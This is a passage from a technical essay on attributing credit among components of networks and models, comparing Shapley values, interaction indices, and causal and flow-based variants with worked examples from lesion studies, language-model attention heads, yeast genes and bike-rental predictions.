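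The two accounts overlap, since a unit that always helps a little, and helps more as the main signal weakens, fits both. Two invented systems show how the extreme cases differ. In one, a backup supplies 7 points if the main component is missing. In the other, a counterweight cancels 7 of the main component's 10 points.

| Intact components | System with backup | System with counterweight |
|---|---|---|
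| None | 0 | 0 |
| Main component only | 10 | 10 |
| Other component only | 7 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 3 |

Ablating the main component lowers the score by 3 points in both systems. Its Shapley value is also the same in both, at 6.5, the average of the 10 points it adds alone and the 3 it adds alongside the other component. The other component gets 3.5 as a backup and −3.5 as a counterweight. Ablating only the main component wouldn't show which role the other one plays. Ablating both would, because once the main component is gone, removing the backup lowers the score by another 7 points, while removing the counterweight doesn't change it.

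In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of compensation in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. They used the same kind of sentences as Gong and colleagues, and ablated heads that supply the correct name. In some runs they also froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, either the backup heads alone or the backups and the heads that normally suppress the correct name. The losses below are in logits.

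| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better without the ablated heads, and most of its compensation came from weaker suppression. The suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so weakening them can recover less in the largest. In a single-lesion study, the ablated heads would therefore appear useless in the smallest model and important in the largest, although their direct contributions are nearly equal.

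### The component or the response

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the parts that take over when that layer is ablated. Rushing and Nanda consider a component that has a large direct effect but whose loss the rest of the network fully makes up for. They ask whether such a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

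The Shapley value doesn't settle how to share the credit, because it depends on which parts the investigator lists as components. In the system with a backup, the main component gets 6.5 if the backup is listed, since half the weight falls on states where the backup is missing. If the backup isn't listed, it stays intact in every experiment, and the main component gets only 3. Normalization is usually left off the list, so its compensation reduces the measured contributions of the listed parts.

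Freezing the rest of the network gives a third answer, 10, which is what the main component supplies directly. This is the right number for explaining how the intact network reaches its answer, and freezing resembles Halpern's method of holding the actual circumstances fixed. Predicting what will happen when a component fails requires letting the rest of the network respond. Freezing can also cause damage itself. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, freezing both groups of heads made the loss twice as large as the contribution that Gupta and colleagues had removed.

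A component's share of credit also depends on the text used to test it. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2-small do the same job as the main heads in other kinds of text. A backup head's share of the performance can therefore be much larger on varied text than on the sentences used to classify it as a backup.

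## How can credit for combinations be reported?

A flashlight works only if its bulb and its battery are both intact. Each part gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although the light goes out if either one fails. In a system where either of two components is enough, each also gets 1/2, but losing just one has no effect on the outcome. The shares are the same in both systems, so an investigator has to report something about the pair as well to tell them apart.

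### Does a joint product have individual shares?

In the flashlight, neither part has a dividend of its own, and the pair has a dividend of 1. Every coalition produces either all of the light or none, so no experiment isolates half of it. A split of 0.9 for the battery and 0.1 for the bulb would be consistent with every row of the table. It would violate symmetry, because the two parts play the same role in v, but the equal split is a convention in the sense that it depends on that axiom.

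The convention has two uses, though neither implies that the bulb produces half of the light. If the two parts wear out in the same way, the half assigned to each is its chance of being the one whose failure puts out the light. The convention also gives someone dividing a repair fund the single number they need for each part.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) turns the alternative into an axiom called interaction distribution. When performance appears only if every member of a set is intact, the axiom gives no credit to smaller groups within that set, unless they are of the largest size the analyst has chosen to report. If the analyst reports single parts and pairs, the flashlight's pair gets 1 and each part gets 0. This describes the flashlight better than giving each part half, but a reader who saw only the entries for single parts would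 mistake the parts for null components.

### Scoring a pair

Two components interact if restoring one changes the marginal contribution of the other. For a coalition T that contains neither i nor j, the size of that change is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Researchers usually call a positive value synergy and a negative value redundancy. The flashlight gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and two interchangeable parts give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

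In larger systems, the interaction between two components depends on which other components are intact. In the system with pumps A and B and pipe C, the pumps' interaction is 0 when the pipe is missing and −1 when it is intact. The interaction between pump A and the pipe is 1 when B is missing and 0 when B is intact.

An interaction index turns these values into one number per set. The Shapley interaction index, which Guillermo Owen proposed for pairs in 1972 and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended to larger sets in 1999, uses weights like those of the Shapley value:

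Iᵢⱼ(v) = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

With three components, both weights are 1/2. The index is therefore −1/2 for AB and +1/2 for both AC and BC.

The Shapley interaction index keeps additivity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom in which a dummy interacts with nothing. It adds a recursive axiom, under which the score of a pair of components i and j must equal i's Shapley value when j is always intact minus i's Shapley value when j is always ablated. Pump A's Shapley value is 0 if pump B is always intact and 1/2 if B is always ablated, so the pair's score is −1/2.

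Kaufman and colleagues define interaction in a way that experimenters can apply directly. They treat i and j as one compound component, calculate its Shapley value, and subtract both i's value with j ablated and j's value with i ablated. For the two pumps, this gives 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, the same as before. The two definitions agree for every pair in every system.

The index does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values of the pumps and the pipe already add up to 1, and the three pair scores add another 1/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess depends on the size of the joint effects. If a system needs all n of its components, the pair scores alone add up to n/2. With ten components, they would total 5 for a performance of 1.

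### Why the axioms no longer pick one rule

Restoring efficiency is easy, but it doesn't restore uniqueness. The uniqueness proof for single components works because symmetry and efficiency leave only one way to divide a dividend among the members of its set. Once pairs can also receive credit, there is more than one way. For the flashlight, a report could give 1/2 to each part and 0 to the pair, or 0 to each part and 1 to the pair. An analyst could even list the ordinary Shapley values, enter zero for every pair and satisfy all four axioms.

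Symmetry and efficiency leave many ways to divide a dividend of 1 for a set of three components among the single components and their pairs. Symmetry requires equal entries for the three components, s each, and for the three pairs, p each. Efficiency then requires only that 3s + 3p = 1, so some further condition has to determine s.

The Shapley-Taylor index uses the interaction distribution axiom, which sets s to 0 and p to 1/3. In a report that stops at pairs, the index gives each component what it adds alone to the fully ablated system, and divides the dividend of each larger set equally among the pairs within that set. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies this axiom along with additivity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

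*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the entries to predict each coalition's score as closely as possible from the sum of the entries for its intact components and pairs. The fit must be exact for the full and empty systems, and it weights squared errors for other coalitions according to their size. Only one set of weights satisfies the four axioms. The result is the Shapley value if only single components have entries. If pairs have entries too, a dividend of 1 for a set of three components gives s = −1/6 for each component and p = 1/2 for each pair.

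The pumps and pipe show how much the reports differ. The last column adds up the squared prediction errors over all eight coalitions.

| Report | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | – | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 1/6 |
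| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Faith-Shap predicts better, but its entries for single components are hard to interpret. The pipe gets the same 1/6 as each pump because its greater importance appears in the entries for pairs. The single-component entries can also have the wrong sign. Suppose each of three components adds 1 point on its own and all three together produce 12 more. Shapley-Taylor gives 1 to each component and 4 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1 and 6, although no component ever adds less than 1 point. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a system of this form to criticize the Shapley interaction index, whose single-component entries also turn negative if one adjusts the Shapley values so that all the entries sum to the total.

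Tsai and colleagues give an equally awkward example for Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit of output, but each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so five people produce 3 units and all eleven produce nothing. Since one person alone also produces nothing, every Shapley-Taylor entry is zero. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, which shows both the work and the friction. If each pair loses only 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives every pair +0.1, which makes friction look helpful.

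Shapley-Taylor is therefore better for describing what appears as someone assembles a system from nothing, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting how a damaged system behaves. Efficiency is no reason to prefer either one. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that one can average the Shapley-Taylor credits over orders with unequal probabilities and still get the right total, though this generally violates symmetry.

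Dropping the efficiency axiom allows coalitions to be weighted more equally. The Banzhaf interaction index averages Δ over all coalitions of the other components, with equal weights. Marichal and Mathonet recall that if we fit a sum of terms for single components and pairs to the outcomes, counting every coalition equally, a pair's index is its coefficient in the best fit. For the pumps and pipe, this fit reduces the squared error to 1/8, but it predicts 9/8 for the intact system.

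### A harmful input and the loop that cancels it

The Space Invaders network that Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned shows what pair scores can reveal. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the wiring by adding and removing connections, and had also adjusted their strengths. Twelve neurons received a compressed version of two successive game frames, and six output neurons represented the possible actions. For each single lesion, the network played 512 rounds of 16 games. To calculate the Shapley values, Fakhar and Hilgetag tested around 70,000 combinations of lesions.

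Surprisingly, cutting neuron 0's loop to itself did far more damage than silencing the whole neuron. Single lesions made the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 seem unimportant, but multiple lesions gave it a large negative Shapley value and gave the loop a large positive one. Cutting both connections restored the performance lost when only the loop was cut.

The activity of the neurons explains why. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action." Neuron −4 excites it, and its loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and outcompetes neuron 4, the output for an action that the intact network often chooses. The agent then stays still too often and scores poorly. If the connection from −4 is also missing, nothing overexcites neuron 0 and the agent plays normally. Silencing neuron 0 does little damage because it removes both connections.

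This mechanism explains the loop's share better than it explains why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. If silencing neuron 0 always removes the excitation along with the loop, the mechanism does not explain why the neuron has a large positive value. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the neuron's importance to its loop, but the neuron-level experiments could not remove the loop without also removing the excitation.

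Single lesions that changed the correlations between neurons' activity more also did more damage, which seemed to support the single-lesion ranking. The Shapley values showed no relationship to the size of that change. The support for the single-lesion ranking is weak, though, because both measurements came from the same single lesions and so miss any effect that appears only when two connections are gone.

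### What the sign leaves out

Fakhar and Hilgetag computed the interaction of every pair of connections and found the strongest synergy between the loop and the input from −4. A simplified version of the circuit shows what this synergy consists of.

| Intact connections | Loop and input | Bulb and battery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

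The interaction is +1 in both systems, although the bulb and battery produce light together and the loop only cancels a harm that the input causes. The network does no better with both connections than with neither. The Shapley values are +1/2 for the loop and −1/2 for the input. The dividends show the cancellation directly, with −1 for the input and +1 for the pair. A reader therefore needs the single-component entries to interpret a pair's score.

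Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled only 100 orders for the pair scores, a tenth as many as for single connections. They looked for paradoxical lesions only among pairs whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean, and the number they report depends on this cutoff, which they call arbitrary. The evidence for the loop is stronger because they also traced it in the neurons' activity.

A negative interaction need not mean redundancy either. In the worm data of Kaufman and colleagues, the neuron pair ASH had a negative share, and its interaction with the top-ranked pair, ASE, was negative for serotonin, biotin and cyclic AMP. Each pair contributes less when the other is intact, but they aren't backups for each other here. Because other experiments have linked ASH to the avoidance of toxic chemicals, Kaufman and colleagues predict from the negative interaction that ASE will oppose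 avoidance.

The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether the analyst adds up gains from restoring components or losses from ablating them. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports ablations of attention heads and selected MLP units, separately and together, in several medical language models. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24 percent smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. If the effects are losses of performance, however, parts that are both needed produce the same pattern. Removing either the bulb or the battery lowers performance by 1, and removing both still lowers it by only 1. The heads and MLP units may therefore lie along a single pathway instead of backing each other up. The paper describes the result as a single unreplicated measurement.

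Averaging can also hide an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a system that works if a majority of its components are intact. With three components, any two are complementary when the third is missing (+1) and redundant when it is intact (−1). The Shapley interaction index averages these values to 0 for every pair, and the index for the triple is −2. Shapley-Taylor up to pairs instead assigns all the credit to the pairs, 1/3 each, and none to individual components.

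Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that no single signed number can represent uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. They replace it with three numbers per component, based on its marginal contributions:

- Uniqueness is the smallest marginal contribution.
- Redundancy is the contribution to the empty coalition minus the smallest one.
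- Synergy is the largest contribution minus the contribution to the empty coalition.

The main example from Aghilar and colleagues is a model that reports whether an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the answer, but knowing all three improves performance by 1/2. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair 1/4. Aghilar and colleagues object that other indices, including Shapley-Taylor, give each pair zero and lose the synergy. Those indices give pairs zero only when the report also includes triples, and Shapley-Taylor then gives the full 1/2 to the triple. If the report stops at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6.

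The three numbers can also miss a backup. Pump A adds nothing to the empty coalition, 1 when only the pipe is intact, and nothing when the other pump is running. Its smallest contribution is 0 and its largest is 1, so its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 1, although it has a perfect backup. Aghilar and colleagues also define measures for pairs, based on the largest positive and negative values of Δ. These detect the backup, giving the two pumps a redundancy of 1.

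Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten attention heads from the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the correct name, and measured every combination. They could distinguish redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. One head had negative uniqueness, meaning that restoring it made the prediction worse in at least one coalition. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that a head may look redundant only because another head suppresses it.

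### A short formula and a gene it omits

The complete list of dividends avoids these ambiguities but can be hard to understand. Five yeast genes already give 32 terms, and Kaufman and colleagues consider the full formula unintelligible to a biologist. To shorten it, they first kept only the terms that differed significantly from zero. They then removed the smaller ones for as long as the formula stayed within a preset level of accuracy. The result is the formula used earlier to illustrate dividends, which has six joint terms, all including *RAD18*.

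The formula fits what the genes do. *RAD18* helps modify a ring-shaped protein that holds the copying enzymes on the DNA. *REV3* codes for an alternative copying enzyme that can take over at damaged stretches. *RAD24* and *ELG1* code for proteins that may load such rings onto the DNA.

Kaufman and colleagues drew two hypotheses from the separate terms. The formula predicts 39 percent of normal survival when only *REV3* is missing, so yeast probably has another copying enzyme that these loaders serve, and they suggest the one encoded by *RAD30*. It predicts 26 percent when only *REV3* and *RAD18* are intact, so there may be other loaders, or the *REV3* enzyme may work partly without one. They would not have reached either hypothesis from the Shapley values of *REV3* and *RAD24*, because those values combine what each gene does with and without the other.

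The shares include small effects that the formula leaves out. *CTF18*, which codes for a third possible loader, has a 4 percent share made up of many small dividends, each too weak to keep in the formula. A biologist who saw only the formula would conclude that *CTF18* does nothing. The shares show that it contributes a little, but not with which partners.

Part of the 4 percent may also be noise, because about a third of the survival scores were predicted rather than measured. Errors in those predictions affect the small dividends, so removing those terms may discard noise as well as real biological effects. More measurements of knockouts with and without *CTF18* would help to separate the two.

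### Finding combinations in large networks

Most networks have too many combinations to list them all. The 51 connections in the Space Invaders network form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 triples. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a software package that calculates 18 indices and related measures exactly for small systems. For test problems with up to 16 players, they measured every coalition in advance, which takes up to 65,536 measurements per problem. They describe the choice of index as a trade-off, with Shapley values as the simplest report and the complete set of dividends as the most accurate.

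Larger systems require an assumption about which combinations matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few do and that each involves few inputs. Its method handles about 1,000 inputs to a language model, whereas earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress," for example, single-word scores make both "never" and "fails" look positive, but hiding "never" turns the model's judgment negative. SPEX identifies the two words as a pair.

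SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients rather than searching for dividends directly, because dividends magnify errors in the scores. The dividend of a set of five components adds and subtracts 32 scores, so independent errors of 1 point in each score produce an error of about 5.7 points. A Fourier coefficient compares the average score when an even number of a set's members are missing with the average when an odd number are, so it uses every coalition's score. Kang and colleagues choose which inputs to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels. The resulting list of combinations reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20 percent better than scores for single inputs did. With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find sets of up to five, of which there are about 79 million.

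*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs to about a tenth. Butler and colleagues found that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its subsets with one fewer member usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so they train trees to predict the model's output and then extract the coefficients from the trees. The method works less well when a large set matters but its subsets don't, as when performance depends on whether the number of intact components is odd or even.

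Butler and colleagues also tested internal components by setting the outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, in three groups of three layers, and measuring accuracy on history questions. They used the results to choose which heads to keep. At every pruning level they tried, their pruned models answered more new questions correctly than models pruned using one score per head or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the last layers than in the first.

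This is good evidence that combinations of heads matter, but it doesn't show that a person can understand them. On text and images, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of the full list, and they admit that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. A long list still works for pruning, because a computer can search it for the best heads to remove. For a human reader, a few joint terms next to the single shares are more useful, provided the investigator also reports how well those terms predict the effects of combinations of damage that were not used to choose them.

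## Should causal order change the shares?

The bulb and the battery of a flashlight get equal shares because losing either one puts out the light. But the battery drives the bulb, not the other way around. The symmetry axiom can't reflect this difference, because v doesn't record which part acts on which.

Frye, Rowat and Feige argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) that equal shares can hide what we know about causes. They study the input features of a predictive model, where v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Two features meet the condition for symmetry if they carry the same information about the output, usually because each determines the other. If one also causes the other, an analyst might want to give the cause all the credit. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola likewise conclude in *Beyond Shapley* (2026) that symmetry has to be relaxed when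 one feature determines another.

### Averaging over fewer orders

Frye and colleagues keep the marginal contributions but stop giving every order the same weight. Their asymmetric Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ_R w(R) · [ v(P(R, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(R, i)) ]

where the weights w(R) are never negative and sum to 1 over all orders R. Their main choice gives equal weight to every order in which causes come before their effects, and no weight to the others. A component then gets credit for what it adds when its causes are already in place and its effects are not.

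Game theorists call rules of this form random-order values. All of these rules, and no others, satisfy efficiency, additivity, the null-component axiom and monotonicity. Monotonicity forbids negative shares when restoring a component never lowers performance. Without it, a rule could give the bulb 2 and the battery −1 and still satisfy the other three axioms. Frye and colleagues state the result without monotonicity, but *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it.

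The remaining class is very large and even includes rules that use a single fixed order. Sundararajan and Najmi apply such a rule to a model that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1. The last input gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. Their example refutes an earlier claim that efficiency and Young's strong monotonicity make symmetry redundant.

The choice of orders determines how a random-order value divides a set's dividend among its members. Each member gets the dividend times the probability that it comes last among them. If all orders are equally likely, the members get equal shares. If causes must come before their effects, a component that affects another member never comes last, so it gets none of that dividend.

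### An upstream part and a downstream part

Suppose part U drives part D, and D produces the output. The table compares the shares for a system that needs both parts with those for a system where either part is enough.

| Order of restoration | Both needed: U | Both needed: D | Either enough: U | Either enough: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

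When the system needs both parts, restoring U achieves nothing until D is also restored, so D gets all the credit. When either part is enough, restoring U alone produces the output and D adds nothing, so U gets all the credit. Putting causes first therefore favors the downstream part in one system and the upstream part in the other. Someone who believes that root causes deserve more credit can't rely on this ordering to assign it.

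The two systems can be the same chain under different experiments. Suppose U passes a signal to D, which passes it on. In the first experiment, the experimenter knocks parts out of the working chain, and the signal gets through only when both parts are intact. In the second, the experimenter starts with a silent chain and forces parts into their active state. Forcing either part is enough, because an active U activates D. Putting U first gives D all the credit in the first experiment and U all the credit in the second. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each part in both experiments, because reversing the order of restoration turns one experiment into the other, and the Shapley value counts an order and its reverse equally.

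This explains why causes often receive large shares in studies of input features. A feature's causes provide information about it, so they can partly stand in for it when it is unknown. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helped predict the features that came later.

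Ablation works the other way, since a disabled downstream part blocks anything from upstream. In the system with two pumps and an outlet pipe, putting causes first gives the pipe 1 and the pumps nothing. If an engineer moved the pipe to the inlet, each pump would get 1/2 and the pipe would get nothing, even though the value function would be the same.

*HiveMind* (2025) uses causal order more safely. It divides credit among language-model agents whose workflow ends with a "trader" agent. Its method saves computation by skipping coalitions that can't produce an output, but still aims for the ordinary Shapley values. If every agent feeds into the trader, adding agents in causal order would instead give the trader all the credit, because a coalition produces no output until the trader joins.

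Restricting the order makes more sense when the order is chosen to answer a particular question. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which men and women applied to different departments at different rates. To test whether gender affected admission other than through department, they put department before gender. Gender then got almost no credit when department explained the whole gap in admissions, but it got some when unreported referrals also favored men. This order puts the effect before its cause, since gender influenced the choice of department.

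In another test, they put the 178 time steps of one-second brain recordings, which a network used to detect seizures, in chronological order. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, so no part was systematically more informative than another. The shares still fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, because the early steps got the credit for coming first. The running total of the shares was still useful, as its value at each step closely matched the accuracy of a model trained only on the steps up to that point.

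### Changing the value function

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, leave the weights alone and change v. They define v(S) as the model's average output when someone sets the features in S to their actual values by intervention:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means that features downstream of S respond to the change, but features upstream do not.

Suppose a model predicts 100 more bike rentals for each extra degree of temperature and ignores the season. One winter day is 4 degrees colder than the yearly average, although we would expect a winter day to be 10 degrees colder. The model therefore predicts 400 fewer rentals than average.

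| Rule | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, ignoring the causal link | 0 | −400 |
| Causal Shapley | −500 | +100 |
| Asymmetric, season first | −1,000 | +600 |

Setting the season alone lowers the expected temperature by 10 degrees and the prediction by 1,000 rentals. If the temperature is already set, setting the season doesn't change the prediction. Causal Shapley values average these two effects, −1,000 and 0, so the season's share is −500 rentals.

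Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change from setting the feature's value while the unset features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when those features respond. Here, the season's −500 is entirely indirect and the temperature's +100 is entirely direct.

They found a similar pattern in real rental data from Washington, D.C. On an October day and a December day in 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. The explanations that ignored the causal links were nearly the same for both days, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

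All four Shapley axioms still hold for this v. But, as in the earlier y² example, they apply to v, not to the model's formula, so the season gets credit even though the model never uses it.

Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the same kind of intervention and can explain real-world outcomes as well as model predictions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. If v(S) depends on what we observe, learning that someone has a degree changes our estimate of their age. But giving someone a degree doesn't make them older, so that estimate stays the same when v uses interventions. A variable that doesn't cause the outcome, directly or indirectly, gets zero.

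Giving zero to a feature that does not cause the outcome is right when attributing causes, but not always when weighing evidence. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. Diabetes and breakfast both raise blood sugar, so a large breakfast makes a high reading less suspicious, and Shapley values based on observation make breakfast look protective. Do-Shapley values would give zero to both breakfast and blood sugar, since neither causes diabetes in this example, although blood sugar is good evidence of it. Martin and Haufe therefore observe the feature they are scoring and intervene only on the others. Breakfast then gets zero and blood sugar keeps its credit. This method does not guarantee efficiency, because each feature has its own set of experiments and the shares need not add up to a common total.

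Most of this repair is unnecessary for planned ablations because they are already interventions. When an experimenter silences a neuron, the neurons it drives respond, and v measures the result.

For researchers who have only observational data, the methods now take much less computation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that setting a variable cuts off the influence of anything that acts only through it. In a chain of 20 variables, only the variable closest to the outcome matters among those that are set, so v has at most 21 distinct values instead of about a million. The paper also proves that if the causal graph and the data determine the effect of setting each variable alone, they determine the effect of setting every combination.

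Causal order can also make asymmetric values easier to compute. Companeetz and colleagues consider data in which one feature drives all the others, which are otherwise independent. Computing ordinary Shapley values for such data is intractable, even for a model that uses a single feature. Asymmetric values that put the driving feature first are feasible to compute for models such as decision trees, because only independent features remain to be added. The software package *shapr* (2025) calculates both asymmetric and causal values from a partial causal ordering.

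### Uncertain orders and loops

Asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay the same. The order is therefore irrelevant only if the inputs don't interact. Independence is not enough, although *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the symmetric and asymmetric versions as identical when the inputs are independent.

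Lee, Liu and colleagues tested how much the causal graph affects the shares, using the same census data. Replacing the coarse ordering with a more detailed one changed the shares noticeably, even though the model and v stayed the same. When they changed single links in the detailed graph, most changes shifted the shares by less than 5 percent, but changes to a few links shifted them much more. An analyst can use this test to find the links that need the most careful checking.

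Many biological and artificial networks also contain loops, such as the connection from neuron 0 to itself in the Space Invaders network. When two neurons inhibit each other, no order puts every cause before its effects. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes orders that violate priorities instead of forbidding them. If nothing else distinguishes the components, an order's weight is proportional to e^(−βV), where V is the total strength of the priorities it violates and β sets the size of the penalty.

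In the flashlight, if the battery has a priority of strength 1 over the bulb, the bulb's share is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The share is 0.5 when β is 0, as under the Shapley value, 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.95 when β is 3. No measurement of the flashlight determines β. Lee, Tang and colleagues describe β as the evaluator's preference and recommend reporting the shares for a range of β values.

### Giving credit to connections

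In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both ways of using causal order. Asymmetric values can hide the effect of a downstream feature, while causal Shapley values split credit among features on the same path. A feature can therefore lose credit just because the analyst adds more of its effects to the graph.

Their alternative gives credit to the connections between features. Every feature starts at a background value, such as its value in a typical case. The method sends one source's actual value along a path to the output, updating each feature on the way, and credits the change in output to every connection on that path. It repeats this for the other paths, finishing each path before starting the next, and averages the credits over the orders that this rule permits.

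In the chain from U to D to the output, both connections get 1, because the whole signal passes through each. In the bike example, the connection from season to temperature gets −1,000, and the day's unusually warm weather contributes +600 to temperature. The connection from temperature to the model gets the sum, −400. The report therefore contains both the season's full effect and the temperature's effect on the model's output.

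Efficiency now applies to each cut, a set of connections that separates the sources from the output. The credits across any cut must add up to the total change, but the credits of all the connections together need not, and in the chain they add up to 2 for an output of 1. Symmetry is no longer a separate axiom because it is built into the equal averaging over permitted orders. A new axiom, boundary consistency, requires a connection to get the same credit in every cut that contains it. Wang and colleagues prove that only their rule satisfies boundary consistency, additivity, the null condition and efficiency for each cut.

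On linear models, their method recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while the comparison methods made mistakes on at least one. This test mainly checks that credit goes to the right places, since update order makes no difference in a linear model. The method also requires a complete causal graph without loops.

Flow credits are better for tracing a signal than for predicting the effects of damage. If two running pumps feed one pipe and either pump alone is enough, each pump's connection gets a credit of 1/2 and the pipe's connection gets 1. But cutting one pump's connection would leave the flow unchanged.

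### Applying the rule layer by layer

Some methods for neural networks apply the Shapley value one layer at a time, passing each unit's credit back to the units that feed it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the result then depends on how the network is arranged. Their example multiplies three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
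| Layer by layer, multiplying x₁ and x₂ first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer by layer, multiplying x₂ and x₃ first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value for the whole network | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both networks compute the same function, and every input is equally necessary. If credit is assigned layer by layer, the last multiplication splits it equally between x₃ and the product of x₁ and x₂, so x₃ gets half and x₁ and x₂ get a quarter each.

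Someone studying components could reply that arrangement is exactly what they want to learn about. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* surveys research on teams of language-model agents and concludes that their performance depends crucially on the workflow and communication paths, not just on which agents are present.

That is a good reason to measure v separately for each workflow. If rearranging the agents changes how some coalition performs, v changes, and the Shapley values can change too. But the two multiplying networks respond identically to every combination of missing inputs, and no experiment on the inputs could distinguish them. Assigning credit layer by layer still gives x₃ twice the credit of x₁ in one network and half in the other.

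An experiment on the internal connections could distinguish the two networks. One network has a connection that carries x₁ times x₂, and the other has one that carries x₂ times x₃. Shapley Flow gives 2/3 to whichever of these connections is present, and gives each input 1/3 in both networks. The arrangement therefore affects the credit of the internal connections but not the credit of the inputs.

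## Do the shares survive a change in what counts as one component?

Whether to credit a network's inputs or the connections inside it is a choice of grain, meaning what counts as one component. Even the machine with two pumps and a pipe involves such a choice, because an engineer could list the pumps as one unit, or the pipe as two sections, without changing the machine.

### Four lists for one machine

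Suppose the experimenter always ablates the two pumps together. Water then flows only if the pump unit and the pipe are both intact, so each gets 1/2. Treating the pumps as one component raises their joint share from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the pipe's from 2/3 to 1/2.

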